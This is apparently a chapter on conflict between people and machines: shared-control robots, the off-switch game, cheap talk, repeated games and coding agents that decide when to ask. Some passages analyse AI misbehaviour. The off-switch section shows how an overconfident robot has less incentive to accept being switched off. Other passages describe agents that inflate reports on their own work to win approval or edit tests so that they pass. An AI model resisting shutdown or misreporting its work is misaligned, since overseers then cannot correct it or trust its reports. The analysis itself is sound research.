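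*Improving Tracking through Human-Robot Sensory Augmentation* (2020) describes a robot that uses a Kalman filter to estimate first the strength of the person's corrections and then the path the person is trying to follow. The robot combines this path with its own measurements of a moving target, so the person acts as an extra sensor. This only makes sense if both are following the same target. If the person is deliberately going elsewhere, the robot will treat a disagreement about goals as information about the target.

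More recent controllers also allow for the limits of human planning. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, tested one on 30 people wearing a powered wrist exoskeleton. The controller plans only a short way ahead, as people do, and repeatedly uses recent movements to re-estimate what the person is trying to minimise. A single setting determines whether the robot mainly saves its own effort or the person's. The interaction stayed stable, people used less effort, and changing the setting changed how they behaved. The person and the robot had the same path to follow, so the setting affected only how they divided the work.

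People also differ in how deeply they reason about what the machine will do. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) prepares a set of models in which people and robots reason about each other to different depths. The robot then updates the probability of each model while it shares control with the person.

### Planning for the worst case

A robot can also plan for the possibility that its model of the person is wrong. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) have a robot choose its movements as though the person would respond in whatever way was worst for the robot's objective. They treat the interaction as a zero-sum game, even though nobody expects the person to be hostile, because a plan that is safe against the worst response is also safe against the others.

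Without limits on what the imagined person might do, such a robot would be useless, because a worker could always walk into a drone's path and the drone would keep backing away. Christie and Losey therefore let the designer decide how far the imagined person may depart from the predicted movement. Suppose a drone's software predicts a worker's walking speed and allows for an error of 0.3 metres per second. When planning three seconds ahead, it has to leave an extra 0.9 metres. If it allows for an error of 1.2 metres per second, it has to leave an extra 3.6 metres, which is more space than many rooms have available. In simulations, wider margins led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

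The exact calculation takes too long to do in flight, so the method starts from a simplified version of the problem that it can solve quickly. It then randomly changes the person's imagined movements to find worse cases, and the robot's plan to find better answers.

Christie and Losey tested it with 24 people, who walked between stations collecting blocks for a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. Everyone spent five minutes with this method and five with an older one that uses only the simplified problem. With the new method, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and they rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed more circuits, but that difference could be due to chance. Both methods allow for a difficult person, so the study doesn't show how much safer doing so is than trusting an ordinary prediction.

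The worker and the drone had different tasks, but neither needed the other to fail. Worst-case planning suits this kind of conflict, where the two only have to stay out of each other's way. It would work badly for the load on the rail, because a robot that treated every pull as hostile would never accept the person's help.

### Blending the inputs

Many systems skip the game and simply average the two inputs. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, give this as the most common form of shared control:

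combined input = α × person's input + (1 − α) × robot's input

Suppose a car blends the two steering commands electronically, with α = 0.6. The driver steers for 10 degrees left to pass a cyclist while the assistant commands straight ahead, so the wheels turn 6 degrees. A driver who gets used to this will ask for nearly 17 degrees to get 10. If a software update then makes the assistant steer 10 degrees left for cyclists too, the driver will get 14 degrees and swing out too far.

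Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the assistant steers right, averaging their inputs can send the vehicle straight into it. Reducing the assistant's weight doesn't remove this danger unless the weight gets close to zero.

A common refinement gives the robot more weight when it is more confident about the person's goal. For the cook reaching for a jar or a cup, a designer might set the robot's weight at 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal. The robot then has no influence when the two goals are equally likely and complete control when one is certain. After three steps towards the jar, p is 95 per cent and the robot has 90 per cent control.

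That saves the cook a lot of effort if she wants the jar. If she wants the bowl behind it, which is not on the robot's list of goals, the robot has most of the control by the time she needs to correct it, and her correction counts for only a tenth of the combined input. A robot should therefore treat resistance as evidence that it has the wrong goal, and not only as an input to average. Franceschi and colleagues mention a similar controller, which gradually reduces its help to zero as the user pulls away from the predicted goal.

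### Feeling the other party's pull

With electronic blending, the driver has to work out from the car's path that the assistant is steering differently. With force feedback, a motor turns the steering wheel itself, so the driver and the assistant act on the same wheel like another pair of springs. If the driver holds the wheel at 10 degrees to the left while the assistant pulls towards the centre, the driver can feel which way the assistant is steering and how strongly. The driver can overrule the assistant by pushing harder, and the assistant's sensors can measure that push.

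The stiffness of the assistant's spring is a compromise, because a stiffer spring is better at holding the lane for a distracted driver but more tiring to overrule. The driver also has to guess why the assistant is pushing. Similarly, the first officer at Nagoya felt a heavy control wheel but didn't know what the autopilots were doing at the tail.

In their study of role arbitration, Franceschi and colleagues varied who led according to the situation. The robot took over when the arm came close to an obstacle, the limit of its reach, a position in which it could not move freely, or its final target. Otherwise the person led and the robot helped. This time, the robot estimated the person's target from the direction in which the person pushed, instead of being given it.

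Five people moved the arm to a target and back, using this method and two standard ones. The standard methods were manual guidance, in which the robot only follows, and impedance control, in which it acts like a spring attached to a planned path. The researchers gave different information to the person and the robot in each of three tasks.

| Task | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Lead changes with the situation |
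|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle that only the robot had data about | Person hit it | Pair almost always avoided it | Pair almost always avoided it |
| Obstacle that only the person knew about | Avoided, but two people overextended the arm and triggered an emergency stop | Avoided, with some movement beyond the safe range | Avoided, with the least movement beyond the safe range |
| Extra stop that only the person knew about | Reached accurately | Missed, because the robot pulled back to its path | Reached accurately |

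Each standard method failed when the party with the relevant information could not lead. Impedance control also generally required the most force from the person. In the first task, changing who led required more force than manual guidance did. Franceschi and colleagues regard this extra force as communication, because people could tell from it that the robot was taking over.

Five people is a very small sample, and the researchers had asked them to give way when they felt the robot take the lead, so the study does not show what happens when someone refuses. A driver might also reach the right place with little effort but not feel in control, and the study's measures of force, collisions, range and accuracy would not show this.

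### When deferring pays

Some conflicts are about whether the machine should act at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's objective is the person's payoff, but the robot is uncertain what that payoff will be.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

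Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They will sometimes stop a good action and sometimes allow a bad one:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting as long as e is below 0.4. In this example, 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. The same holds for any other probability, so the robot should defer to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it would be if it went ahead. (If the action is more likely to be bad than good, the robot also has to compare deferring with switching itself off.)

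A more confident robot therefore has less reason to defer. If it gives the action a 95 per cent chance of being good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off when it is too certain about what they want and has evidence that they are irrational.

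This is worrying because the confidence may be mistaken. When the cook's bowl was missing from the list of goals, the jar's probability rose above 99.99 per cent within ten steps. The omission makes her correction necessary, but it also makes the robot so confident that, by the rule above, it should ignore her unless she errs less than once in 10,000 decisions.

The rule also assumes that switching off is harmless, which may be true of a robot arm over an empty table but not of an aircraft about to land. If switching off is worth −5, the value of deferring falls to 4 − 11e, and deferring beats acting only when e is below about 0.18. In such cases, giving the person a safe action to choose, such as climbing to a safe height, would be better than giving them a plain off switch.

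Deferring is the better choice in this game mainly because the robot's objective is the person's payoff. Suppose the machine were instead a booking assistant whose objective counts only its operator's commission of 3 per booking. Acting without asking is worth 3. Asking a customer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because she will turn down the bad bookings. Better judgement on her part would not change this, since the assistant's objective gives no value to what she knows.

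In an intermediate case, the assistant's objective includes both the customer's payoff and a commission of c. Acting is then worth 2 + c, and asking a customer who never errs is worth 6 + 0.6c, so the assistant asks only while c is below 10. If the customer errs 10 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 7. A small commission may therefore have no visible effect until the stakes change. Requiring the assistant to ask as a fixed rule is safer than relying on its objective to make it ask.

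### Negotiating a goal

If neither party defers, they need a way to settle on a goal. For the load on the rail, this means choosing α. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, in which it matters what each party would get without an agreement.

At rest in the tug of war, each party's cost per second is 0.25² for the distance plus 0.0001 × 25² for the effort, which comes to 0.125. If they agree on 0.75 metres, the load stays in the same place but the effort disappears, and each party's cost is halved. Both would in fact be better off with any agreed target between about 0.65 and 0.85 metres, which corresponds to values of α between 0.29 and 0.71. A person offered 0.60 metres would do better to keep pulling. (The simulations by Franceschi and colleagues put the person's limit higher, at 0.6, but they used other settings and included the cost of moving the load.)

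The range depends on how well each party could hold out. When the robot's effort is penalised only a quarter as heavily, both parties gain from any target between about 0.53 and 0.74 metres, so most of the possible agreements are now closer to the robot's target. A fair division of the gains would still favour the party with the stronger motor. This may be acceptable between two companies, but a designer who works out α this way makes the weight given to the person's goal depend on the choice of motor.

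A halfway compromise also fails in many conflicts. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, connected pairs of people by a virtual spring and had them reach for the same end point, each passing through a different point on the way while keeping the force in the spring low. A path halfway between the two points would have missed both. *Computational joint action* explains that the game has two Nash equilibria, and in both the partners travel together through one point and then the other. Both partners can reach their goals if they find this route and agree on the order.

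Finding it was the difficult part, because each person could see only their own point. Chackochan and Sanguineti varied what people could learn about their partner. Some only felt the spring, some also saw its force on a screen, and some saw their partner's position. This information affected how their joint strategies developed. A person and a robot face a similar problem if they exchange only force.

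A machine that negotiates should therefore communicate both its target and the reason for it. If the robot is pulling towards 0.5 metres because there is a crack in the rail at 0.7, a compromise at 0.75 puts the load past the crack. Once the person knows about the crack, the two may no longer disagree. If the robot's target is only the default setting from the last job, the person can change it.

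### Who should have the last word

In the off-switch game, the party less likely to be wrong should decide. The answer is similar in the role arbitration study, where the party with information about the danger should decide. Both answers are sensible when the parties agree on what counts as a mistake, such as hitting an obstacle. They don't help when a person simply prefers the load at 1.0 metre, because there is no mistake to avoid.

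In conflicts of that kind, the person whose work it is should normally make the final decision. People gave the machine its objective, and the machine bears none of the consequences if the load ends up in the wrong place. The case for overruling the person is strongest when other people would be harmed, the harm would be permanent and there is no time to ask. Even then, the machine should enforce a limit that people set in advance, and the person should know where that limit is.

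A robot can resist like a spring near the edge of its reach instead of stopping completely. The resistance warns the person but lets them continue if they push hard enough, which matters if the robot's data are wrong. A hard stop is better where one mistaken push could injure somebody.

The power to overrule the computer is only useful if the person can use it under pressure. An override that responds to a hard push on the controls, like the modification Airbus offered before the Nagoya accident, suits an emergency but requires strength. Someone who cannot push hard enough, such as a patient in a powered exoskeleton, needs a button or a spoken command that does the same thing.

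## Communication and cooperation under conflicting interests

People who cannot overrule a machine can still influence it through what they tell it. Suppose a university's computers run a scheduler, a program that divides computing time between jobs based on how many hours users say their jobs need. If the scheduler's only objective were to finish one user's job, that user would benefit from answering accurately, as in an assistance game. But the scheduler also has to leave time for other people, so it aims to give each job exactly the hours it needs. The user wants five extra hours in case something goes wrong, and so gains by overstating what the job needs.

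The scheduler can't solve this by subtracting five hours from every request. Users who noticed the deduction would add ten hours instead, and they would add more if the scheduler subtracted more.

### How much a free message can convey

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the two parties' interests differ somewhat, the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a simple version that fits the scheduler. The true need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side wants to keep its own loss low:

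scheduler's loss = (need − amount given)²

user's loss = (need + b − amount given)²

Here b is how much more the user wants than the scheduler would give. If 1 stands for 100 hours, b is 0.05.

The scheduler responds to each message by giving the average need in that range. For the ranges to be stable, a user exactly on the boundary between two of them must find both messages equally good. If the boundaries are θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this means that

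θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b (here 0.2) wider than the one below it. Three ranges with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the scale. Four would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| Message | True need | Hours given |
|---|---|---|
| "Small job" | 0 to 13.3 hours | 6.7 |
| "Medium job" | 13.3 to 46.7 hours | 30 |
| "Large job" | 46.7 to 100 hours | 73.3 |

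A user who needs 13 hours would like 18. If they call the job small, they get 11.3 hours less than they would like, and if they call it medium, they get 12 hours more. They therefore call it small, because the next step up is so large that exaggerating would leave them worse off.

The ranges become fewer and wider as interests diverge. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

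| Extra hours the user wants | Most messages that can work | Typical error in the hours given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

With only one message, the scheduler gets no information and gives everybody 50 hours. This can happen even when b is small, because it is always stable for users to send arbitrary messages and for the scheduler to ignore them.

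The user also loses from this. With three messages, the user's average loss is 0.0184, about seven times the 0.0025 they would lose if they always told the truth and the scheduler believed them. Both sides would gain if the user had a way to make honest messages credible.

The scheduler could also commit to a rule. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes are possible when the receiver can commit to a response in advance. If the scheduler promised to grant every request as stated, users would ask for five hours more than they needed, and the error would be five hours instead of 12.6. This promise would work badly if some users wanted far more than five extra hours.

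### When the machine is the sender

An AI agent that reports on its own work may have a similar bias. Suppose a person wants to trust a piece of work exactly as much as it deserves, on a scale from 0 to 100, but training has rewarded the agent for winning approval, so its objective favours five points more trust than the work deserves. By the same arithmetic, the person would learn no more from the agent's exact score of 87 than from the word "good". If the objective rewards acceptance however bad the work is, the person learns nothing from praise, because the agent would offer the same praise in every case.

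Comparisons can be informative even when interests conflict. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who earns the same from either and nothing if the buyer walks away. The value to the buyer of each product, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, so the buyer can trust the comparison and buys two times in three instead of one time in two. Both sides gain. Similarly, an agent that gains only from having a draft accepted could credibly say which of its two drafts is better. A slightly higher commission on one product could make the seller's comparison dishonest, and any feature of the agent's training that favoured one kind of draft could do the same to the agent's.

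Applying the model to AI agents in this way is an analogy. The model assumes a sender that always chooses the message that best serves its objective, but a language model's training may make it more honest than that. The language model may also be wrong about its own work, and better incentives would not fix that.

### Several people and one machine

People can also gain by misreporting what they want to a machine whose only goal is to serve everyone. If the office thermostat receives requests for 19 and 23 degrees and averages them, the room is at 21. The person who wants 23 can get it by asking for 27. The other can respond by asking for less, until the requests reach the ends of the dial, at 15 and 27 degrees. The room is then at 21 again, but the requests no longer show what either person wants.

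Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem for a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then tries to do what is best for the group. When two people's demonstrations are averaged, one person can bring the average to their own ideal by showing twice that ideal minus the other person's. Someone whose ideal is 23, when the other person's is 19, would show 2 × 23 − 19 = 27. The researchers used a version of this rule to construct misleading demonstrations for a robot on a small grid. One simulated person cared about two features of the grid. An honest demonstration was best for this person when the other cared about only one of those features, but a misleading one was better when the other cared only about a third feature.

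Changing the way the robot combines the demonstrations doesn't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to the case where the demonstrations matter little in themselves compared with what the robot does afterwards. In that case, the only fixed rules that always give each person a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others are those that allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person decide.

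The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences, so a machine can sometimes do better in a task where the possible preferences are more limited. A thermostat with three users could choose the middle request. If they wanted 19, 21 and 23 degrees, the person who wanted 23 would gain nothing by asking for 27, because the middle request would still be 21. This depends on everyone preferring temperatures closer to their ideal, and most choices a robot might make for a group do not lie on a single scale.

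Honest demonstrations can mislead the robot too. Suppose one person values option A at 0.6 and option C at 0.4, and another values B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. C is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8, but each person demonstrates only their favourite, so the robot never sees anyone choose C. As one remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. This gives people a reason to reveal their second and third choices.

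### Making misreporting expensive

Lying becomes less attractive when the demonstration itself has consequences. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties settled at random. The first person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The second votes for the 0.4 option, and the third votes for the 0.1 option. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for their second choice, it wins and they get 0.4, so they do better by lying.

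Now suppose each person votes by operating the robot once, and benefits from that choice before the robot acts for the group. Honesty gives this person 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so honesty is better. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with three voters and three options, voting by demonstration adds no opportunities for manipulation to those that exist when votes are announced, and removes some of them.

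With more demonstrations, a person has to give up more to keep lying. If each dishonest turn loses this person at least 0.1 and the robot's one final choice can gain them at most 0.5, they can't benefit from more than five dishonest turns. Over 200 turns, at least 97.5 per cent of the choices will be honest. But if the robot goes on to act for years, the person may gain overall from a few hundred dishonest turns. Long demonstrations also have a drawback, because the robot serves only one person at a time until they end.

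### Playing with the same partner again

Many dealings with machines are repeated, so each party has something to lose. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses a version in which both players get 30 points if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. A promise to cooperate should therefore be uninformative, because a player who meant to defect would make the same promise.

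In their experiment, however, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a player could expect four more. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Defecting gains 7 points now but loses 13 in every later round, or 52 on average. Defecting raises a player's expected total only if the chance of another round is below 35 per cent. Permanent defection by both players is also stable, though, so they still have to settle on cooperation, and free messages can help them do so.

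Crandall and colleagues tested this before language models could hold a conversation. For *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), they compared 25 algorithms across many kinds of two-player game. The best all-rounder, S++, works as follows:

1. It calculates a set of strategies from the rules of the game. Some offer a compromise and punish a partner who departs from it, some offer a compromise without punishing, and one learns the best reply to whatever the partner does.
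2. It sets an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it treats as achievable.
3. It discards the strategies that could not reach this level and follows one of the others for a few rounds.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it actually received, and chooses again.

S++ soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but in a first study S++ and its human partners cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with other people either. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, which adds messages chosen from a fixed list. S# announces what its current strategy will do, including any punishment, and favours strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who repeatedly fails to follow them.

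The researchers ran three studies of these messages with 220 people and 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated with each other even more often, because they kept their promises and did not abandon cooperation once it was working. Many people abandoned it, which almost always reduced their earnings, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises.

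### Partners that people know are machines

Crandall's study could not show how people treat a partner they know to be a machine, because participants didn't know who their partner was. Karpus and colleagues tested this in the United States in 2021. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares those results with a repeat of the experiment in Japan. About 600 people in each country played one round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

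In the trust game, the first player can take a safe 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and nothing for their partner. The table shows how often people cooperated. For the trust game, it includes only second players whose partner let them decide.

| | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
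| Trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Americans expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but exploited it much more. In Japan, the differences between how people treated the AI and a person were too small to distinguish from chance. Players in Japan also felt guiltier about exploiting the AI, at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The tendency to exploit an AI more than a person is therefore not universal. The players would never meet their partner again, so they had nothing to fear from exploiting it.

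Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment in which people could talk freely, over repeated rounds, with a partner they knew was a machine. The 234 participants each played seven games of several rounds, most of them with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 81.2% |
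| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 83.2% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69.0% |

A single conversation produced nearly all the gain in cooperation, probably because the model rarely caused breakdowns that later conversations would have had to repair. The model almost always cooperated in the first round, with or without a chat. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in more than 80 per cent of cases, and in nearly all cases when there was no chat. Without a chat, the model then punished the person for 2.4 rounds on average, so one impulsive choice could lead to large losses.

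Players usually did what they said they would, except when they made threats. Across messages from both people and the model, players who said they would cooperate if their partner did went on to do so in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, but they carried out only half of their threats to punish.

The comparison with human partners is less clear, partly because some of the gap comes from the model's own steady cooperation. People cooperated only about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, and in the last three games this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The locations also differed. The sessions with chat and GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster, while those without chat and those between people took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two groups of students comparable. A difference between the groups is unlikely to explain a jump from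 45 to 81 per cent, but it could explain a smaller one.

Other recent experiments have had mixed results. Anwar and Georgalos cite three from 2025 in which cooperation fell when people knew they faced an AI. They also cite Niszczota and colleagues (2025), who found that talking increased cooperation with language models even in single-round games, where in theory a promise should have no effect.

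### What can take the place of a shared goal

GPT-5.2 and its human partners each had their own score, yet they cooperated most of the time once they could talk. Repetition helps explain this, but it encourages cooperation only if the parties remember what happened. The researchers reset the model before each new game, so it had no record of how the person had behaved in the last one. A machine that loses its memory after every session can reward or punish someone only within that session. A travel site that most customers use once also has less reason to cooperate, because it has little future business to lose.

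Verifiable signals help even in a single encounter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an AI agent can attach test results that it cannot fake, and the quality of its work is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the person assumes that work without results is worth 50 on average, the agent does better to attach them whenever the work is worth more than 50. Work without results is then worth only 25 on average, so the agent should also attach them whenever the work is worth more than 25, and so on down the scale. The person should therefore treat missing results as a sign of low quality, as long as they know that the agent had results to attach. A passing test is not verifiable evidence if the agent could have edited the test.

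Commitments make it safer to rely on what a partner will do next. S#'s punishing strategies, for example, continue until the partner has gained nothing from breaking the agreement, so the partner does best by keeping it. A program can carry out its threats every time, which people often fail to do. But whoever runs the program can change it after people have started to rely on it, so users need a commitment that also binds the operator, such as a contract or a published rule that an outside auditor can check.

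The ability to leave limits how badly a partner can treat someone. If a customer would pay $4 per trip to avoid the effort of switching to a rival booking site, an operator that wants to keep her can't overcharge her by much more than $4 per trip. This protects her only if she notices the markup and has a rival to go to.

Being able to leave easily can also undermine cooperation, because a partner who cheats can leave too and start again with somebody new. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data in which people whose partners kept changing cooperated only 28.5 per cent of the time. In the same situation, several small language models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, which would make them easy to exploit. Where people and machines change partners often, each new partner needs access to some record of the other's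 past behaviour, such as reviews or a complaints register.

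## AI agents that work for hours on a person's behalf

A driver and a steering assistant correct each other every few moments, but a programmer who gives a job to an AI agent may type one sentence and come back after lunch. In that time the agent can make hundreds of choices without any feedback from the programmer to show that one of them was wrong.

A one-sentence instruction leaves out most of what the programmer intends. "Add a login page" doesn't settle how long passwords should be, whether to use the company's existing user database, or which old browsers the page has to support. The agent has to fill in these details, though the programmer may have firm views on some and may never have thought about others.

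In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asked a language model for a function that splits a text file into words. The model's function also changed everything to lower case, removed the punctuation and dropped common words such as "the", none of which the user had requested. The user later corrected these assumptions, but the final version was still wrong.

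An agent can narrow such gaps by inferring the goal from the existing code and earlier requests. Some doubt usually remains, and then the agent has to guess or ask.

### When to ask

Suppose a wrong guess costs the programmer 30 minutes of rework and a question costs 2 minutes. If p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, then

average cost of guessing = 30 × (1 − p)

This equals 2 minutes when p is 93.3 per cent, so the agent should ask whenever it is less than about 93 per cent sure.

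The rule has a long history in software design. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned emails for signs that the user might want to make an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wanted help and another for when they didn't. The program weighted these values by its probability estimate and chose the option with the highest average.

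A coding agent faces the same three options when it comes across an outdated file that nobody mentioned. Suppose updating the file would save the programmer 20 minutes if they want it done, and undoing the update would cost 30 minutes if they don't. If p is now the probability that they want it, the average costs in minutes are

- 20p for leaving the file alone
- 2 for asking
- 30 × (1 − p) for updating it

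The agent should leave the file alone when the probability that the programmer wants it updated is below 10 per cent, update it when the probability is above 93 per cent, and ask in between. If the programmer is concentrating on something else and would lose 10 minutes to an interruption, asking is best only between 50 and 67 per cent. If the interruption would take more than 12 minutes, asking is never best. A question to someone who has gone home could delay the job until morning, so the agent should ask what it can before the person leaves.

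Horvitz also recommends doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut could not find an exact time in an email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. An AI agent can similarly leave an email as a draft instead of sending it.

The rule works well only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that assigns 95 per cent to guesses that are right only 80 per cent of the time will never ask about them, even though each one wastes 6 minutes on average.

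Even when an agent's probabilities are accurate, small chances of error add up over a long job. Suppose an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. Every choice is above the threshold, so the agent asks nothing, but the chance that all ten are right is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how the mistakes combine. If each takes 30 minutes to fix separately, guessing wastes 15 minutes on average and asking ten questions takes 20, so guessing is slightly better. If a single wrong choice spoils a four-hour job, guessing wastes 96 minutes on average (0.40 × 240). The 93 per cent threshold was too low for that job because it was based on every mistake being quick to fix. The agent should ask most about early choices, since it will build later work on them. The person could probably answer all ten questions in less than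 20 minutes if the agent sent them in one message.

### When the instruction arrives in pieces

Questions help only if the agent can combine the answers with the information it already has. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 instructions into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems. One problem began with the question of how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later messages added how fast he made snowballs, how many he wanted and how quickly they melted.

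Fifteen language models received instructions in their original form, split into pieces within one message, or split into pieces that a simulated user sent one per turn. The researchers ran each combination of model, instruction and format ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The models scored 95 per cent as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction, but their scores were 39 per cent lower on average when they received one piece per turn.

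The best tenth of the models' runs scored only about 16 per cent lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A person who has seen an agent do a job well once may therefore expect too much of it the next time.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often attempted a full answer before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on these earlier attempts even after the user had supplied the missing details. Restating everything in a last message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when it received the full instruction at once, 59 per cent when it received one piece per turn, and 77 per cent when a last message restated all the pieces. When a long conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with a complete instruction is probably better than adding another correction.

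*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models get lost because of a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not because they lack capability. The high scores with a single message support this explanation. But GPT-4o still fell well short after the restatement, which left nothing out, so stating intent clearly does not fully undo the effect of a confused conversation.

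The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 414 tasks adapted from the earlier study. It also added cases in which the user suggests a change and then decides against it, as people often do. In one task, a customer buying four bags considers buying two. If the customer keeps to four, the right answer is still $300.

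| How the model received the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with two extra clarifications | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

The rejected change lowered the score the most, although it left the task unchanged. Many of the new errors contained details from the rejected suggestion, as if the user had accepted it. These models keep requirements that don't apply, while the pilots' flight computer described earlier made the opposite mistake and dropped altitude limits that still applied. Clarifications that didn't change the task also lowered the score, so explaining more is not always safer.

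Some models did much better on code. GPT-5.6 Luna and a DeepSeek model scored at least 85 per cent in every version of the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88 per cent on code over several turns, but only 58 per cent when the user added the two clarifications. A programmer therefore can't assume that a strong coding model will keep track of a long discussion.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training a model to imitate a copy of itself. The copy received only the final version of the task, in one message, while the model in training received the whole conversation. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 percentage points across four models. However, the users in the study followed a script, and real people change their minds less predictably.

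### Why agents may ask too little

A model that uses answers badly has less to gain from asking questions, but training may also discourage them directly. Wu and colleagues point out that standard training methods reward each reply separately, which favours an answer that looks complete over a question whose benefit comes later in the conversation. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks could have a similar effect if it doesn't count the time people spend correcting the result.

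CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed, gives credit for those later benefits:

1. The model produces alternative replies to the same message.
2. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply, typically for two more turns.
3. The program scores the whole conversation for success at the task, the amount of text the user has to read and write, and how engaging it is.
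4. Training makes the replies that led to better conversations more likely.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way on coding tasks and then gave it unfamiliar questions, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before the training | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the training | 53% | 28% |

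The trained model asked far more often when it needed to, but it also asked over a quarter of the time when it didn't. Whether this saves time overall depends on how much time questions and wrong guesses take up. Suppose that half of all guesses about ambiguous requests are wrong and that, as before, a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and a question takes 2. The trained model would then save time compared with GPT-4o if more than about 9 per cent of requests were ambiguous.

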